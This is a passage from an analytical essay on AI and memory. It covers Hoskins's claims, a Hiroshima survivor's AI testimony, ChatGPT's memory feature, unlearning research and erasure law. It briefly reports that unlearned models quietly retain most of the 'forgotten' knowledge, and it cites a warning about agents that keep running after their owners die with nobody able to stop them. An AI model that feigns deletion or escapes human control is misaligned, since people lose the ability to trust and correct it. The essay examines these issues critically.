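In *Fall of Living Memory*, van der Does and Hoskins ask what can fill "the place and function of human testimony". A recording of Kajimoto can perform much of the function, since visitors learn what she saw and may be moved by hearing her describe it. Her place is harder to fill, because a living survivor can notice that a child is frightened and change what she was about to say, refuse a question, or decide at 93 that she was wrong about something she said at 91.

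Inquirer Plus reports that Mioko Tokuhisa, a peace studies researcher at Musashi University, welcomes any effort to preserve survivors' stories but thinks nothing works as well as meeting a survivor who can show what the events felt like. Tokuhisa also cautions that memory is not necessarily reliable. A device will repeat a survivor's mistakes unless somebody adds a correction.

Hoskins sees some value in letting the past fade, but he values the memories of the hibakusha as a warning about nuclear weapons. In their case he worries more about impersonation and about people using their testimony for new ends. He gave a lecture at the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum on 15 March 2024, the day after the interview with Kajimoto, and proposed that Japan pass a law giving survivors special status. The law would stop others from endlessly remaking their words, voices and images for purposes the survivors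 never intended. It is unclear whether the Japanese government has taken up the idea.

Such a law could help with what worried Kajimoto's family, for example by requiring consent for each new use of a recording and settling who decides after the survivor's death. It would do less to stop strangers, because many survivors have published memoirs and given filmed interviews, and someone abroad could use these to clone a voice with little risk of facing a Japanese court. Lawmakers would also have to leave room for teachers, film-makers and grandchildren to retell survivors' stories. Kajimoto has spent more than twenty years telling people what happened, and it would not help her if the law made them nervous about repeating it.

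Limiting the protection to hibakusha is also hard to justify. Since 2024, a memorial centre in Hamamatsu has exhibited a similar AI console featuring Tamako Noda, whose mother died in an air raid there in June 1945. Noda's voice seems to deserve as much protection as Kajimoto's. A general right to decide whether others may imitate you after your death would cover both women, though it would not have helped Joaquin Oliver's parents, whose son had no reason at seventeen to leave instructions.

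## Forgetting, ownership and the loss of human control

Hoskins wants a law to protect the hibakusha, but he thinks that everyone's past is now open to reuse. His wider argument runs through much of the 2024 article and comes to roughly this:

1. People leave data behind without knowing how others will later use it.
2. Companies train AI models on the data, and nobody can then take themselves back out.
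3. Chatbots and AI agents keep producing new versions of people and events.
4. Law changes too slowly to stop this.
5. So the past passes beyond human consent and control.

AI agents are systems that take actions on their own as well as answering questions. Hoskins shares a worry raised by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who says there is no way to know "what mouldering agents might stick around as circumstances change". For example, an agent that a man sets up to send his grandchildren a story every birthday might keep running for years after his death, with nobody left who knows how to stop it.

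The first four steps are mostly about individuals. They could show that people lose control over their own pasts, but the conclusion is about humans in general, who include the staff of AI companies. When a company decides to keep its users' conversations, some control over the past may pass from the users to the company.

Hoskins named three forces behind the change in a talk in May 2025. According to the abstract in the University of St Andrews' *CIMS Seminar, “Synthetic Memory”* (2025), machines are pushing humans out of the making of memory, anonymity is ending ("the past is watching you"), and forgetting is ending, so the past will haunt several generations.

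Fairly good evidence supports the claim about anonymity. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models comments that people had posted on Reddit under pseudonyms, and asked for each writer's location, income, sex and other personal details. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. One clue to location was a writer's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre typical of Melbourne. Knowing someone's city and income does not reveal their name, and people who post little are still hard to identify. But a pseudonym that protected someone in 2012 may not protect them now, and it is too late for them to write those old comments more carefully.

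### What ChatGPT remembers

In 2024, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature, Hoskins described the feature as a personalised form of surveillance. He also wrote that models were forging a long-term memory, but the model doesn't change when ChatGPT remembers something about a user. As the newsletter post *LLMs have no memory* explains, a model has only what it learned in training and whatever a program loads into its context window, the text it works from when it answers. ChatGPT stores information about users separately and adds what seems relevant to the context window. If a user has mentioned a nut allergy, ChatGPT may add a note about it when they next ask for a recipe.

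OpenAI can therefore delete a note about a user without changing the model, but deleting something the model learned in training is much harder. The second step of Hoskins's argument is about training, so his example of the memory feature doesn't support it.

ChatGPT's memory feature supports Hoskins's worry about who decides what to remember. At first, ChatGPT mostly saved a note when a user gave it a strong cue, such as "remember I'm travelling to Singapore in July", according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. In April 2025, OpenAI added a process that compiles memories from past conversations in the background. Since June 2026, it has been rolling out a version that builds the whole memory this way.

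Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found that ChatGPT users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the 2,050 saved memories in the study. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. These figures probably make users look more passive than they were. Dash and colleagues counted a request only if the message contained a word such as "remember" or "store", so they would have missed someone who wrote "I'm vegetarian, please keep that in mind from now on".

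The content of the saved memories is more worrying. About half contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Of the 65 participants with saved memories, 35% had health information in theirs, although OpenAI's policy was not to store such details unless users asked. The exact percentages are doubtful because GPT-4o did the labelling, and its labels for personal data matched the researchers' only 74% of the time. Even so, few people who mention an illness while asking for help with an email expect ChatGPT to save it.

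Users can read, correct and delete a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave things out, and that the option "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete anything. Memory can also draw on a user's files and on connected apps such as Gmail. A woman who wanted ChatGPT to forget her divorce would have to remove it from the summary and any saved memories, delete every conversation in which she mentioned it, delete her solicitor's letter from her files and disconnect her email. She can do all this, so her past is not beyond her control, but she has to remember everywhere the divorce is recorded.

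She could also take her memories to a competitor. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that Anthropic's tool for importing memories into its chatbot, Claude, is just a prompt. It tells the user's old chatbot to list everything it has stored and confirm whether the list is complete, which the user has no other way to check.

In 2021 Hoskins and his co-author Halstead introduced a term that fits this situation, "grey memory", meaning memory held in technologies that hide who owns it, who uses it, what it costs and how long it lasts. They argue that it pushes deliberate remembering out of people's reach. The woman with the divorce can see only some of what ChatGPT holds about her, and can't easily tell which email or conversation influenced an answer. Companies could reduce this greyness, since much of it comes from how they design their products. OpenAI has already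 reduced it a little by showing some of the sources behind a personalised answer.

European data protection law also helps, because it gives people the right to get a copy of their data. Dash and colleagues could do their study only because the participants had used this right to get their data from OpenAI and then donated it.

### Whether forgetting has ended

Hoskins argues that AI reverses both of the usual causes of forgetting, failed encoding and failed retrieval. It can reconstruct events that nobody noticed at the time, like the couple's afternoon in the café, so a failure to encode no longer means the event is lost. Services that record everything offer a "total memory" in which retrieval never has to fail. One of his examples, Rewind, recorded what appeared on a user's screen and made it searchable. The founder of Personal.AI told him the goal was to automate memory until "people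 don't have to worry about it".

But neither of these changes stops a person from forgetting. A man who has to look up in Rewind what he agreed in a meeting has still forgotten it. Hoskins says that such services create a past people don't need to remember, which ought to make them forget more. So the word "human" seems wrong in the claim that human forgetting has effectively ended, which appears in the booksellers' description of *Memorybot*.

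People can no longer count on others forgetting. Suppose a woman posted something cruel at sixteen. She may have forgotten it, and so may everyone who read it, but an employer can still find it twenty years later. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made this case in his 2009 book *Delete* and proposed that digital information should have an expiry date. Generative AI makes the problem worse because the employer can ask an AI agent to read everything she ever published and report anything embarrassing, instead of having to look for it themselves.

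Much of the digital past does disappear, however. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Meta bought the company behind Rewind, by then called Limitless, in December 2025. The Rewind app closed soon afterwards, and anyone who had relied on it for a total memory had to find a replacement.

ChatGPT also forgets by design. OpenAI considers it a fault if ChatGPT's memory still places a user in Singapore after the trip has ended, and the new system is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". People update their memories of their own plans in a somewhat similar way. However, the original conversation stays in the user's history even after ChatGPT's memory changes.

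AI models can lose parts of the past as well. Hoskins mentions "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose rare events. He treats it as a way of poisoning the past, but it also counts against the idea that forgetting is ending. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a little-known massacre, and each document a model writes has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning it. If developers train the next model only on a thousand of those documents, there is about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of them mentions the massacre. If none does, later models trained in the same way can't recover it.

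Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of loss in experiments published in *Nature* in 2024. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that it depends on discarding the original data. They analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model, over many generations of training. When each generation's data replaced the last, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations. When they kept the old data and added the new, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times that of the first generation, however many generations followed. Their experiments with language models were consistent with this.

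Developers have good reason to keep text written by people, so a full collapse seems unlikely. But the limit of 1.64 applies to average error, and a model can perform very well on average while containing almost no information about a massacre that few people wrote about.

Hoskins warned in the 2024 article that the living memory of the atomic bombings was vanishing, yet in a 2025 talk at the University of St Andrews he described the past as inescapable. Both can be true because the number of recordings of survivors can rise while fewer and fewer people know what the survivors said. He argued in 2024 that having a record is very different from being able to find, understand and use it, and that producing too much makes this harder. AI then offers a substitute, so a student who asks a chatbot about Hiroshima gets four clear paragraphs in a few seconds and may never hear any of Yoshiko Kajimoto's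 900 answers.

This is a good answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the end of forgetting. If nobody finds or watches a recording, people have forgotten what is in it, in the ordinary sense of the word. Hoskins has a better case for saying that people can no longer choose what lasts. The woman who posted something cruel can't be sure it is gone, and a family can't be sure their videos will outlive the company that stores them.

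### Taking yourself out of a model

Hoskins finds it difficult to imagine an effective right to be forgotten in the AI era. He dates the European right to 2012 legislation, but the European Commission had only proposed the legislation that year. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice recognised a right to have some search results removed, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018.

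Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they have withdrawn their consent, or when the organisation no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. The exceptions include freedom of expression, historical research and archives kept in the public interest. Without them, the right would seriously damage collective memory, because a war criminal, for example, could use it to have records of their crimes erased from archives.

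The right works reasonably well for a chat history or a saved memory, which a company can find and delete. It works badly for a trained model, because deleting a document from the training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Researchers call attempts to remove the document's influence "machine unlearning". Retraining the model without the document is certain to work, but it is far too expensive to do for each request. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data among several smaller models and combining their answers, so that developers would need to retrain only the model trained on the document. But each small model learns less from its share than one model would from all the data, and companies don't build their big language models this way.

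Methods that need less computation adjust an existing model until it stops giving the unwanted information. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these in 2024. With methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, the model kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. After the researchers compressed the model to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure was 83%. Most of the knowledge had apparently remained in the model, and a person who had asked for erasure would have had no way of noticing.

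A company can also block a model's output without changing the model. In 2023, the Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery that he had in fact helped to expose. By late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its answer when it was about to write his name. It did the same with the name of Jonathan Zittrain, the scholar whose warning about agents Hoskins quotes. This kind of filter can stop a past that never existed from spreading, but it removes nothing from the model, and it also prevents ChatGPT from naming other people called Brian Hood.

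Regulators disagree about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store any, so people can demand erasure from a company's records but not from the model. The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, and that authorities could order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model.

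Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while a London court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. The rulings concern different laws and models, so they don't settle the matter for personal data, but the Munich ruling makes it harder to argue that a model never contains its training data.

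It is possible to delete a whole model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the company behind Ever, a photo storage app, delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. The company had also kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. This case is about as close as any to what Hoskins fears, and the regulator did act. But Hoskins is more or less right about trained models, since no regulator is likely to order OpenAI to delete a model that hundreds of millions of people use because one of them wants to be forgotten.

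### Who controls the past

Hoskins describes a "battleground between humans and computers" over the shaping of reality. Pilkington, in *Myopic memory*, thinks the important conflict is between people who own the computers and people who don't. He argues that companies develop AI to make a profit, so handing memory over to AI means handing it to capitalism and those who benefit from it. He also argues that decades of neoliberal policy have left people with too little time and security to question what they get. He calls the result "myopic memory", in which quick, convenient answers replace a deeper understanding of the past.

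Pilkington's account explains the memory feature better than Hoskins's does. People at OpenAI, not ChatGPT itself, decided that it would compile memories in the background, and they present this as a way to make the product more useful. Pilkington's second argument is weaker because it would need evidence that people questioned the past more before neoliberalism. His short commentary offers a framework for research but no such evidence.

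Ownership can also be a problem without a profit motive. NHK is a public broadcaster, yet according to Hoskins, Kajimoto has no specific ownership of her recorded answers. Taking AI away from private companies would not by itself give people ownership of their recorded memories.

Pilkington is a co-author of *The AI Memory Machine*, and his influence seems to show. The publisher's description places the subject within "the framework of capitalism" and says that a new industry of memory determines who controls the machine. This largely answers his objection, since it identifies an industry with owners, while the 2024 article writes mostly of humans and computers. But the description also says that memory technologies "duplicate, displace, and substitute for the once human", so the older conflict between humans and machines remains.

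A group of memory scholars raised a different objection in a commentary on AI hype in *Memory, Mind & Media*. They argue that people often credit generative AI with too much agency, partly because companies market it as more human than it is. They prefer to call chatbots "text generators", and see remembering as something that people and technologies do together. On this view, talk of AI taking over the past risks repeating the companies' advertising. It can also excuse the companies, because nobody is to blame for what a machine does beyond human control.

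One of Hoskins's own examples supports them. He describes low-paid workers in Kenya who screened out violence and sexual abuse during the development of ChatGPT, and who said the work left them with trauma, anxiety and depression. He concludes that as machines take over memory, they create more work for people, who have to clean up the results. But this means that people still take part in making memory, though in worse jobs and out of users' sight.

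However, the commentary concentrates on chatbots that respond to prompts, and its objection is less convincing for systems that act without one. Makhortykh (2024), in *Shall the robots remember?*, takes such systems more seriously. He distinguishes communication about the past between humans, between humans and "robots", and between robots alone, where a robot is any automated system, including software, that finds or generates material about the past. A chatbot that sends a query to a search engine is communicating with another robot, and so are Wikipedia's editing bots when they undo each other's changes. He warns that systems might exchange information about someone's past and predict that the person is likely to become ill or commit a crime, without anyone checking how they made the prediction.

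Makhortykh notes that people still build these systems and supply their data. The systems run without supervision, but people can sometimes control a system they don't supervise. Banks' computers exchange payments all night with nobody watching, but staff can trace a payment the next morning and often reverse it. Anyone can likewise read the history of a Wikipedia article that bots have edited and restore an earlier version. But someone whom a computer has wrongly marked as a likely criminal may never find out. Hoskins's fear is justified where people can't inspect or undo what a system has done. As a remedy, Makhortykh wants survivors, their descendants, museums and scholars to help set the rules for systems that handle the past, so that companies such as OpenAI and Meta don't set them alone.

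In *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, Öhman (2025) argues that AI is the human past itself, processed until it can act in the present. Data are traces of what people did, and training refines them into a model much as a refinery turns the remains of dead organisms into fuel. Öhman therefore rejects the idea of a battleground between humans and machines, and argues that even scholars who write about hybrids of the two keep treating them as opposing sides. He sees the struggle as one between the living and earlier generations. For example, judges reinterpret the law as society changes, but if courts come to depend on systems trained on old rulings, past judges gain power over present ones.

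This is almost the reverse of Hoskins's first claim. Hoskins fears that AI cuts people off from the past by inventing one, whereas Öhman fears that the real past will have too much power over them. Öhman can explain why invented material still sounds familiar, since the model makes it from traces of what people really wrote. He compares a model to a pancake, which consists of its eggs, milk and flour. But a model also depends on the people who make it. Two companies could train models on nearly the same web pages and still produce chatbots that give different answers about the same war, because their staff chose different examples and instructions. Öhman accepts that developers do a great deal of work and that the machine is not a neutral channel, but framing the issue as a struggle between past and present makes developers easy to overlook. They are living people working for particular companies,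 and they can change the chatbot's answers about the war by next week.
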